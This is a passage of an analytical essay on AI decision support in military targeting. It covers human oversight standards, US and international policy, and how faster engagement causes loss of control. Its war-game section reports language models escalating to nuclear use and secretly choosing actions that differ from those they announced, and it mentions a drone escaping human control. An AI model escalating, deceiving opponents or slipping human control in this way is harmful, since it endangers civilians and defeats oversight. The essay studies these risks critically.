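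The software correctly detected a vehicle. If Barakat's account is true, the mistake was deciding that it was a threat. A commander who accepts the military's conclusion would count the detection as a success and might trust the next one more. Even careful commanders are likely to raise the setting over time if most of the reports they get are of successes.

### Tests of similar ideas

Nobody appears to have published a test of the controller since Lowrance and colleagues left experiments to future work in 2022. They wanted to study, among other things, whether being able to adjust the risk setting would make people trust the AI more, though more trust would be an improvement only if the system warranted it.

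The most encouraging evidence comes from medicine. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women, software gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read most of the images, and two read those with the highest scores. In the comparison group, two radiologists read nearly everything. Kristina Lång's team at Lund University reported in 2025 that the new method reduced readings by 44 percent and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the comparison group. False alarms were about as common in both groups.

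That result meets the standard for improvement, since the radiologists did less work and missed fewer cancers. It shows that software can allocate human attention well. But a radiologist still looked at every mammogram, whereas minimum oversight can send a target to final approval without anyone studying the picture. Doctors also learn from biopsies and later cancers whether they were right, and, unlike in targeting, no adversary is trying to fool the software.

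In a related approach that computer scientists call "learning to defer", a program learns from past cases when to answer by itself and when to hand the case to a person. Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues described such a program, CoDoC, in 2023. It compares how accurate diagnostic software and doctors have been at each level of the software's confidence. On a set of past British mammograms, CoDoC reduced false alarms by 25 percent without missing more cancers. The researchers did not test it on new patients.

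CoDoC takes account of the doctors' accuracy, while the War College controller uses the machine's confidence and the commander's risk tolerance but not the analysts' accuracy. If the software gives a truck a score of 66 because a cloud hides half of it, the analyst may not be able to identify it either, and the time would be better spent getting another picture. Analysts might also be better than the software at recognizing some objects that it scores highly. A controller trained on both the software's and the analysts' mistakes could send people the cases where they would help most. It would need reliable records of past targets, which are harder to get than biopsy results.

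Experiments on adaptive automation have adjusted the machine's role to suit the person. In 1996 Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had people monitor an automated system that sometimes failed. Participants who did the task by hand for a while midway through the session were better at noticing failures afterward. In 2009 Parasuraman's team tested people who supervised a simulated drone and ground robot. They noticed more changes on their map when software took over target recognition only after they began to miss things than when it took over at a fixed time.

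These results suggest that the controller should also take into account how well its analysts are coping, because its two current inputs would be the same at the start of a shift and after 14 hours. The 1996 experiment also suggests that people should check some easy, high-confidence detections by hand so that they stay alert to the software's failures, but the controller lets those detections bypass the analysts.

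Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, simulated a team of one person and one AI program weighing the civilian harm from a cyberattack on a city's air defenses. The program's authority changed according to

rate of change = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

With starting values of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35, the rate is 0.18, so the program's authority grows. For the first 30 simulated minutes, the team kept the balance narrowly in favor of the attack. Then trust collapsed, the program abruptly lost its authority and the balance turned negative.

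No people took part in the simulation, so it can't show how a real team would behave. It is also poor evidence that removing authority from software reduces military advantage, because its equations make that advantage depend partly on the software's authority. But it does raise the possibility, which is worth testing, that a system that suddenly hands work back to people when conditions get worse will do so when they are least ready for it.

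The US Air Force has compared people and software in a series of exercises called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. After an early round in 2025, a general said that software had produced ten plans within seconds while people took 16 minutes to produce three, but that not all of the software's plans would have worked. The Air Force later reported much better results for software. It said 97 percent of the best software's plans were viable, compared with 48 percent of the plans from people, who took about 19 minutes.

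The later figures are impressive, although they compare the best software with an average for people. They also measure only planning, since the designers of an exercise decide which targets are real. Software could score well on planning and still plan a strike on a building that had become a school. A short Royal Australian Air Force summary of a US exercise with AI target recommendations describes human judgment as "complementary" to the machine's output. To establish that, an exercise would have to show that people and software together make fewer errors than either does alone.

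Human controllers often don't improve decisions. In a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Where people were better than the AI, the combination tended to help, presumably because they could tell when to ignore it. This supports dividing the work by who does it best, but it also suggests that adding a person at the end may achieve little.

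### What happened in Somalia

Only one public study has tried to measure civilian harm before and after the military adopted this kind of software, and it covers Maven's early use in Somalia. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, published it with The Intercept in November 2026. Shabibi, citing Manson's book, reports that in December 2017 Maven reached a base used by US special forces in Somalia. Bot Mutiny gives the main figures for the two years on either side of that date.

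| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The minimum number of deaths tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. The minimum number of deaths per strike also rose, from 0.39 to 0.52. If it had stayed at 0.39, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so the larger number of strikes accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from about nine in 64 to a little over 30 in 153, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

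Looser rules for strikes are another strong explanation. In 2017 President Trump declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which allowed more strikes with less vetting by other agencies, according to The Intercept (2019). Before that, the rules had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be hurt. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Strikes had already surged in the months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period includes part of the effect of the new rules.

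Nobody outside the military can separate these causes, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Airwars and The Intercept acknowledge this and don't claim that Maven caused the deaths. They conclude only that there is no evidence that it reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Palantir, which joined the project later, told them that its technology is critical to protecting civilians. The figures don't disprove that, but they show what can happen when a force finds more targets and relaxes its checks at about the same time. A commander who turned up the controller's knob during a surge in detections would be doing much the same.

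### From reliability to fit

In August 2026 Pfaff argued that reliability is a reasonable test for classifiers but too narrow for software that proposes plans or predicts what an enemy will do. He also cited an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people are less attentive to it.

Pfaff proposes judging the "fit" between the whole team of people and machines and the conditions they face. He divides fit into three parts. Representational fit is whether the system detects the relevant facts and presents them clearly without overloading anyone. Inferential fit is whether people and software together reach plausible explanations that suit the situation. Adaptive fit is whether feedback leads them to correct their understanding of the situation over time. Staffs would assess all three repeatedly during an operation.

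This describes what went wrong in several of the cases here better than a confidence score could. At Minab, if the reports are right, the software displayed warnings but the staff didn't act on them. That is a failure of the whole team, and no measurement of the software's accuracy would have revealed it. The idea also weakens the case for the controller, which relies mainly on the machine's confidence in its own answer to measure the machine.

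Assessing fit takes staff time, which is scarce when targets are arriving quickly. Pfaff compares trust in such a system to a predator's trust in its senses, since a predator needs to catch only enough prey to survive. But a wrong strike, unlike a missed catch, kills people who had no part in the decision. A targeting team could adapt well enough to win a war and still make more wrong strikes than necessary.

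An exercise could test the controller by both standards. Organizers would prepare several hundred detections with known answers, including friendly vehicles and buildings whose use had changed. Some teams would check every detection, some would use the controller, and others would skip as many detections as the controller does, but at random. All teams would have the same number of analysts and the same time. The organizers would count the wrong targets each team approved and the real ones it missed. They would also introduce new information after approval, such as a bus stopping beside a launcher, and record how many teams canceled the strike in time.

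## What counts as human control in policy and law

Governments have mostly written rules about how large a part a person must play in a decision to use force, rather than about the mistakes a team makes. The rules rely on phrases such as "appropriate levels of human judgment" and "meaningful human control", which set very different requirements for the person who confirms a target.

### Appropriate judgment

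The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in weapon systems", issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive is more specific about weapons than about the people who use them. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or get further instructions from its operator. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls and switch its functions on and off. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them. Users must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, but the directive sets no minimum time for a decision and doesn't specify what evidence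 they need.

The phrase "has lacked a clear definition", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The vagueness is partly deliberate. In a 2018 paper for UN talks, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right amount of judgment varies with the weapon, the setting and even the function within a weapon. A ship's crew with 30 seconds to stop a missile can't deliberate as long as a staff planning next week's strike on a factory.

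The US reading also lets people exercise their judgment early. A commander who decides where and when to switch on a ship's defensive gun has made a judgment about the use of force, even without seeing its targets. That flexibility is reasonable but makes it hard to show that a particular officer exercised too little judgment.

### Meaningful control

Article 36, a British campaign group, began using the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. In a 2016 paper for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes started from the premises that a machine applying force without any human control is unacceptable, and that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, isn't really in control. They concluded that the technology must be predictable, that its user needs accurate information about how it works and where it will operate,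 and that people must be able to intervene in time and answer for the results.

Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar test in 2015. The operator must make an informed, conscious decision and know enough about the target, the weapon and the surroundings to judge whether the attack is lawful. The weapon must also have been tested, and the operator trained to use it.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave a more abstract account in 2018. In their view, a system is under meaningful human control if it responds to the reasons that matter to the people responsible for it, and if at least one of those people understands what it can do and accepts responsibility for its effects. That person could be a designer or a commander rather than the officer who approves the strike. A program that blocks any strike that relies on a ten-year-old record might meet the first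 condition better than an officer who closes the warning.

"Meaningful" is about as vague as "appropriate", but it implies a minimum level of human involvement that applies in all circumstances, even though its supporters disagree about where that minimum lies. "Appropriate" could allow very little human involvement in some circumstances. A draft that UN experts discussed in 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", an attempt to satisfy supporters of both terms.

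### The strict version

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who want limits on military robots, set out a much more demanding version at the UN in 2014. It has three conditions:

- The commander or operator has full awareness of the target area and can notice and react to anything that has changed since the planning.
- They take an active part in the decision, with enough time to think about what the target is, whether the attack is necessary and what harm it may do.
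- They have a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly.

Pfaff and colleagues object that ordinary soldiers rarely meet this standard, even without AI. A gun crew fires at coordinates 20 kilometers away without seeing the target, and can't recall the shell. A pilot may release a satellite-guided bomb through cloud. Read literally, the strict version would rule out much of the artillery that every large army uses. If so many accepted practices fail the standard, it can't by itself explain what is wrong with using AI.

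The objection is weaker if the standard applies to a team. A gun crew often depends on a forward observer, who watches the target and can order the guns to stop before the next shell if a bus appears. Together they may come fairly close to meeting the first two conditions. When software builds a target file from stored records, there may be no observer.

Another reply is that a machine can repeat an error at a scale no soldier could. Suppose 100 analysts each identify one building, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of being wrong. On average they will make five mistakes, and the chance of more than ten is about 1 percent. Now suppose one program identifies all 100 buildings and has a 5 percent chance of a flaw that makes it misread every one. The average is still five mistakes, but there is a 5 percent chance that all 100 identifications are wrong.

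People can share errors too. Before the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reviewers made the same mistake because they relied on the same databases. Engineers who find a flaw in a program can also correct every copy, which is easier than retraining 100 analysts. The danger of repeated errors is therefore a good reason to test software more thoroughly than any individual soldier, and to give someone the power to halt every strike that depends on that software. But it doesn't show that each approving officer needs full awareness of each target area.

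### Software that only recommends

All these standards grew out of a debate about weapons that choose their own targets. The 2012 directive defined an autonomous weapon as one that picks and attacks its targets "without further intervention by a human operator" (quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *weapons autonomy*). The 2023 version kept almost the same definition. Maven doesn't fit it, because a person decides whether to strike.

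The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Under its definition, these weapons may find possible targets, point them out to the operator and rank them by priority. Maven performs the same tasks, but the directive treats them as functions of a weapon. It is unclear whether the directive covers a program that runs on a headquarters' computers and passes its recommendations to whichever aircraft is available.

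This distinction gives designers an incentive to add an approval step. If a drone attacks whatever its software selects, senior officials normally have to review it first. A drone counts as semi-autonomous, and usually avoids that review, if an officer must click "approve" before each attack. This is true even if the officer never refuses a target and so leaves the real choice to the software.

Anthropic set a similar limit. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* reports that the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that today's models were "simply not reliable enough" for such weapons. The report adds that the Pentagon is not publicly known to have put any leading AI model in a fully autonomous weapon. But Claude reportedly ran inside Maven, where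 a person makes the decision, so the company's refusal didn't cover the use that drew scrutiny after Minab.

The law of war has less of a gap. Whoever plans or decides on an attack has a duty to verify the target, whether or not they use software. Additional Protocol I also requires its parties to review whether any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be lawful, though lawyers disagree about whether software that recommends targets counts as one. Without such a review, the software's advice may get no legal scrutiny until an officer is deciding whether to act on it.

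### Twenty seconds with a target file

Suppose software has assembled a file on a building, with the label "barracks", an overhead photograph, a proposed missile and an estimate that no civilians will die. No analyst has checked the file. An officer reads it for 20 seconds, as reviewers in Gaza reportedly did, and approves a strike for six hours later.

| Standard | What the officer must have or do | Does the approval meet it? |
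|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Exercise "appropriate" judgment, if the directive applies | Unclear |
| Meaningful human control | Understand enough to judge the attack | No |
| Strict version | Know the area, have time to think, be able to abort | Only the ability to abort |
| Additional Protocol I | Do everything feasible to verify the target | Almost certainly not |

The directive is the least helpful. The Pentagon could argue that the software isn't a weapon, or that commanders exercised the necessary judgment when they decided how staff should use it. A critic could reply that nobody has exercised any judgment about this building, and the text doesn't settle who is right.

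Small changes to the case affect the other answers. If two analysts had spent an hour comparing the file with recent images and local maps, and the officer knew what they had done, 20 seconds might be enough for meaningful control. The attackers would also have a much better claim to have verified the target. The strict version would still require someone to be watching the building, with time to consider what they saw.

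If the target were instead a launcher about to fire on friendly troops, only 20 seconds might be available. A short check could then be "appropriate" and also all that was feasible, but the approval would still fail the strict version. Supporters of that version would have to accept that the launcher might fire, or make an exception for defense.

A minimum review time might change little because, as at Minab, more time would help only if the officer used it to look beyond the file. A more useful rule would require the officer to record which evidence supports the label, where that evidence came from and how old it is. An inspector could later check that record much more easily than a claim that someone exercised appropriate judgment.

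### The overdue rewrite

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum gave the defense secretary 90 days, until September 3, and required a review every year after that. The Pentagon published both earlier versions of the directive but does not appear to have published a new one by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

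The memorandum gives few clues about what the new version will require of people. Its main aim is faster adoption of AI. It calls for systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities" but never mentions human judgment. Its accountability section makes commanders answerable for protecting Americans' privacy and civil liberties, a duty that wouldn't cover people living near a target abroad.

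The memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. This is a useful requirement for software that runs for months. But a command could meet it without anyone checking a target before a strike, by noticing afterward that the strike had hit a school and correcting the software.

Trump also rescinded a 2024 memorandum by President Biden and its associated guidance. That guidance presumably includes a framework that barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless they had tested it rigorously and trained staff oversaw the estimates. The framework was one of the few US policies that dealt directly with decision support. If nothing replaces it, the gap in Directive 3000.09 will matter more.

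A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid rewrite and asked how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the existing definitions instead of starting again, because people still disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon.

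Better wording would help only if programs followed it. In October a congressional watchdog reported that some Pentagon AI projects, including software for recognizing targets, don't always closely follow the department's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

### The defense bills

The House Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defense bill would require the Pentagon to write or revise guidelines for AI that would "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions associated with the employment of force". The guidelines would clearly cover Maven. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, they would apply to software for developing targets, choosing weapons and recommending attacks.

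Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". He said a traditional planning staff has built-in checks because its members have different expertise, but it is almost impossible to see how an AI system has weighed the same factors. Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, a former Air Force chief information officer, also favored oversight by Congress but worried that the restrictions wouldn't loosen quickly enough as the software improved.

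The provision would require guidelines for the 20-second approval, but the Pentagon would decide what they contained. They could require an independent source for every target, or just repeat the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and leave the officer's work unchanged. "Materially influence" may also be broad enough to cover a program that predicts the weather over a target, so the guidelines would need to separate important uses from trivial ones.

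By contrast, the draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on June 10 kept the word "appropriate" but added specific requirements for the systems, according to the Arms Control Association. Operators would have to be able to supervise the systems, intervene and take manual control, and the systems would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses.

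Investigators could use those records to learn why a school appeared on a target list. The draft largely follows a bill that Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed had introduced in the U.S. Senate (2026), which calls for "continuous and rigorous human oversight". But the bill's requirement to monitor deployed systems applies to autonomous weapons, so it may again leave out software that only makes recommendations. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology and relied for testing on an office whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

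Neither committee's provision had become law by December 8, when the House and Senate released new versions of the bill. The two versions still differed, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). Both chambers must pass the same text before the president can sign it.

### Geneva and Shenzhen

International rules are further away. In November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as blinding lasers, met in Geneva to decide what to do about autonomous weapons. The treaty's 128 parties failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026).

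Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of legally binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to agree on a treaty mandate to opposition from the United States and Russia. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final document.

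The conference instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding. 日本時事新聞 (2026), a Japanese news site, reports in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* that experts will continue drafting until 2028 and then recommend what legal force the text should have. The drafting could still lead to a treaty, but opponents will have another chance to stop it at each stage.

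Even a binding treaty might not affect an officer working from a target file, because the experts' 2025 draft concerned weapons that identify or select targets and attack them without a person intervening in those tasks. Campaigners want more attention paid to the earlier steps in targeting. After the conference, Nicole van Rooijen, the head of Stop Killer Robots, warned that forces were already using AI in the targeting cycle. Widening the draft to cover decision support would probably make consensus even harder to reach.

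The United States and China also discussed the subject in November, when Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026). By contrast, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments included that agreement in their written accounts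 of the meeting.

China has interpreted phrases like "under human control" narrowly before. Its 2022 paper for the UN talks described unacceptable autonomous weapons as having five characteristics, one of which was that nobody could stop them once they had started. Few armed forces would want such a weapon anyway. Bessent's wording, "involved", would be even easier to satisfy, since an officer who approves a target file in 20 seconds is involved in the decision.

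## How faster engagement can lead to loss of control

An officer can be involved in every decision to strike and still lose control of what the force does. Loss of control means the people responsible can no longer understand, correct or stop the use of force in time. This can happen in a single strike if the order to abort arrives after the shell has left the gun. It can happen in a campaign if hundreds of strikes take place before anyone learns that some of the targets were wrong. It can also happen in a conflict if two forces keep responding to each other's moves before either government decides whether it wants a bigger war.

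A safeguard against one of these may do nothing about the others. A working abort button would probably not have saved the school in Minab, because the people who could have pressed it apparently thought the building was a military site.

### An abort that arrives too late

Suppose an officer approves a strike on a launcher, and the guns will fire 90 seconds later. Just after the approval, a drone operator starts to suspect that the launcher is a drilling rig. The operator takes 20 seconds to be sure and 30 to reach the officer. The officer takes 20 seconds to decide to cancel the strike, and the order takes 15 to reach the gun crew. It arrives after 85 seconds, five seconds before the guns are due to fire.

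If new software gets the guns ready in 60 seconds instead of 90, the same order arrives 25 seconds after they fire. Everyone has worked as quickly as before. An abort succeeds only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to pass the order < time until nobody can stop the weapon

Firing quickly after the approval does reduce the chance that something changes at the target after the last look, such as a bus driving up. But it also leaves less time to discover a mistake that was there from the start. Finding and locating targets faster saves time before the approval, so it doesn't shorten the time available for an abort.

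The choice of weapon also affects how much time people have to change their decision. Nobody can recall a shell, but a missile that accepts new orders in flight can add several minutes, unless the enemy jams the radio link. Losing control for even a few minutes can be dangerous. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) describes a US Navy test in which a drone escaped human control for three minutes and caused a tugboat to capsize. The Coast Guard had to rescue the captain.

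### One error behind many targets

A campaign can go wrong even if every abort order would have arrived in time. Suppose one faulty entry in a table of building codes makes the software classify a certain kind of clinic as a barracks. These clinics make up 2 percent of the target list, and they pass review because staff check the targets against the same table. The force makes 40 strikes an hour, and damage reports take six hours to arrive.

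wrong strikes before the first report = share of faulty targets × strikes per hour × delay in hours

At 40 strikes an hour, the result is 0.02 × 40 × 6 = 4.8, or about five wrong strikes. At 400 an hour, it is 48. The software's error rate and the delay are the same in both cases, but the faster force hits ten times as many clinics before it can learn of the mistake.

Control of a campaign therefore depends on how many strikes the force makes before it gets feedback. If a report takes six hours, a force making 40 strikes an hour will make 240 before the report arrives, and one making 400 an hour will make 2,400. To keep the number of wrong strikes in that interval to about five at the higher rate, the force would need reports within 36 minutes, or a target list with a tenth as many faulty entries.

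The lower rate is realistic. Hehir reports that the United States and Israel claimed to have hit 4,000 targets in the first four days of the war on Iran, which is about 42 an hour. She also writes that the United States reportedly aims for 1,000 strikes an hour. That figure may be a misreading of the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, which includes decisions not to strike.

Six hours may be optimistic, because a report helps only once someone has worked out what caused the error and corrected the faulty code, which removes every remaining clinic from the list. By the time news of investigators' preliminary finding about Minab came on March 11, US forces had probably struck more than 5,000 targets. Commanders may have started rechecking other old entries much earlier, but the public record doesn't show whether they did.

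Commanders can also lose track of a campaign even when every target is correct. Hehir points out that the law weighs civilian harm against military advantage strike by strike. A strike that kills ten civilians may be lawful, but 1,000 such strikes in a day would kill 10,000 people, a total that perhaps nobody had considered or approved. Software could easily keep a running count of expected deaths, and a commander could require a new decision when the count reached a set level.

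### Two forces reacting to each other

The third danger can arise even when the databases contain no errors. Suppose Blue holds an exercise near its border with Red. Red's software classifies the exercise as preparation for an attack and recommends moving missile launchers out of their shelters. Blue's software detects the launchers and recommends sending aircraft forward. Red's software then counts the aircraft as further evidence that an attack is coming. Officers on both sides may approve each step because they see a threatening move by the enemy and may not realize that their own side provoked it.

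If each response is 1.5 times as strong as the move before it, the tenth response is about 58 times as strong as the first move. If each is only 0.8 times as strong, the tenth is about a tenth as strong and the crisis fades. Speed determines how long leaders have to intervene, but not whether the crisis escalates or fades. They have ten days before the tenth response if there is one response a day, but only five minutes if there is one every 30 seconds.

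In a 2018 article carried by the Washington think tank CNAS, Paul Scharre called a rapid loss of control a "flash war". Keeping a person in the loop on each side may not prevent one. *Preventing a flash war*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, describes a hypothetical case in which software warns that Russian tanks are crossing the Suwalki Gap, a strip of land along the border between Poland and Lithuania. Commanders with only minutes to respond might have no time to verify the warning and would choose from the options on the screen.

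No known war has started this way, so people who worry about it usually point to the stock market.

### The 2010 flash crash

On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index of US share prices fell about 1,000 points within minutes, then recovered most of the loss. US regulators explained the crash in a report that September, listed on the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the trigger was an investment fund's program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on a day when investors were already nervous.

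The fund's program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9 percent of the whole market's trading volume in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and soon started selling them, including to each other. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. The price fell another 1.7 percent in about the same period.

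The exchange's computers then stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. Buyers came back, and the price began to recover.

*Crash Cart*, a statement by one of the regulators (Chilton, 2010), concluded that there was "no one culprit". The best reason to compare the crash with war is that each program followed its own rules, but together they produced a result that none of their owners wanted. The fund's program also treated high volume as a sign of plenty of buyers, when much of the volume was a reaction to its own sales. Red's software makes a similar mistake if it treats Blue's response to Red's launchers as independent evidence that Blue plans to attack.

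The comparison is weaker for stopping the spiral. An exchange can halt trading for everyone at once, but no authority can halt two armies. The exchanges also canceled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices that afternoon, whereas nobody can undo a strike. A pause in trading gave buyers time to notice that shares were cheap, but a pause in fighting might either calm both sides or give one of them time to reload.

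Physical distance also slows war. Trading programs can respond to each other in thousandths of a second, but aircraft and most missiles take minutes or hours to arrive. Under current US practice, a person also approves strikes that software recommends. A spiral as fast as the flash crash is therefore more plausible between automated air defenses and drones, or in cyberattacks, than between two headquarters planning air strikes.

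The flash crash of May 2010 shows that automatic brakes can make a crisis worse when they act separately. Many trading firms had programs that shut down by themselves when prices moved too far. As these programs shut down separately, buyers vanished, and some shares traded for a penny while others traded for $100,000. The pause that worked applied to everyone in its market. Regulators later required all US exchanges to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10 percent in the previous five, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

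### Language models in war games

Researchers have had language models play national leaders to study how AI would behave in a military crisis. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), the same model played all eight invented countries in each simulation, choosing from 27 kinds of action over 14 simulated days. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict.

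In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players announced an intended action and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight kinds of concession available, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender.

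Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons. It used them in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. This is relevant to machine speed, but Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different stories, so the deadline may not be the only cause.

Three games with deadlines ended in all-out nuclear war. In two of them, the player had chosen a less extreme action, but the game's rules for random accidents turned it into a full attack. Only the player whose action had changed knew about such an accident, so the opponent had to guess whether the escalation was deliberate, as a real government would.

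*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found that models were much less willing to use nuclear weapons. The study gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios, asked each question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time, although models threatened it in up to 22 percent of their answers.

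Part of the gap between 2 and 95 percent arises because the first figure is a share of choices and the second is a share of games. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns, so the two players made about 31 choices per game. If each choice carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, about 47 percent of games would include nuclear use at least once. The rest of the gap may come from differences in the models or stories, or from facing an opponent who also escalates.

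Inconsistency may be the more worrying result for anyone planning to use a model as an adviser. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use on some attempts and neither on others. A staff officer who asked only once could not tell that the model's advice varied.

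Escalation may also be easy to reduce. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the 2024 experiment with one small model. Adding fewer than 50 words telling the model to consider ways to de-escalate before it acted cut its average escalation score by 57 percent. Reducing the randomness of its answers cut the score by 48 percent. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Ten runs per setting of one model are limited evidence for that conclusion, and the experiment didn't measure whether the countries that escalated less achieved their aims.

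None of this research tested a system that armed forces use. Maven's software helps staff find targets and choose weapons, whereas the models in the games decided whether to start a nuclear war. A model that military engineers have set up with custom instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the public version. Jensen and colleagues also didn't compare the models' answers with human ones, so their results can't show whether officers would have been more consistent. Companies have since released more capable models than those tested.

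In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran their own game between two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute, and they argue that even the reason for the escalation is still unknown. The models might have learned it from books about the Cold War, or the games might reward it. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that such games can expose failures but can't establish that a model is safe. In some games, a language model also decides what happens after each move, so its mistakes become facts in the simulated world.

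### Missiles that leave seconds

Slowing down could cause the most deaths in missile defense. A ship's radar 20 meters above the sea first detects a missile flying at a height of five meters when it is about 28 kilometers away. At 900 meters a second, the missile arrives 31 seconds later. If eight arrive together and an officer spends five seconds confirming each one, the confirmations take 40 seconds, so the last missiles hit the ship before the officer can confirm them.

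Requiring a crew to confirm each target would probably get sailors killed when weapons are already heading for their ship. This objection doesn't extend to attacking the launcher that fired the weapons, because the crew usually has more time to make that decision.

Automatic defense can also kill the wrong people, as the Patriot losses of 2003 showed. In January 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at US forces in Iraq, an Iranian air defense crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. An Iranian general said the operator had ten seconds to decide and could not reach his superiors. Iranian investigators reported that the crew had not realigned its radar after moving, so the airliner appeared to be coming from a different direction.

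More careful thought in those ten seconds might have helped a little, but Iranian officials had hours to close the airspace to airliners that night, which would have helped far more.

### Limits set in advance

Closing the airspace is one way for people to exercise control before they switch a weapon on. A commander can limit where a system may fire, for how long, at what kind of object and how many times before a person must renew its permission. The next table compares how these limits would work for a ship and for drones that attack trucks in a city without a person approving each attack.

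| Limit | Ship defending itself against missiles | Drones attacking trucks in a city |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Sea and airspace closed to civilians | Streets that civilians are using |
| Time | Until the attack ends | An hour, during which the streets may fill |
| Target type | Objects coming at the ship very fast or very low | Trucks that resemble launchers |
| Number | 20 interceptors | 20 trucks |

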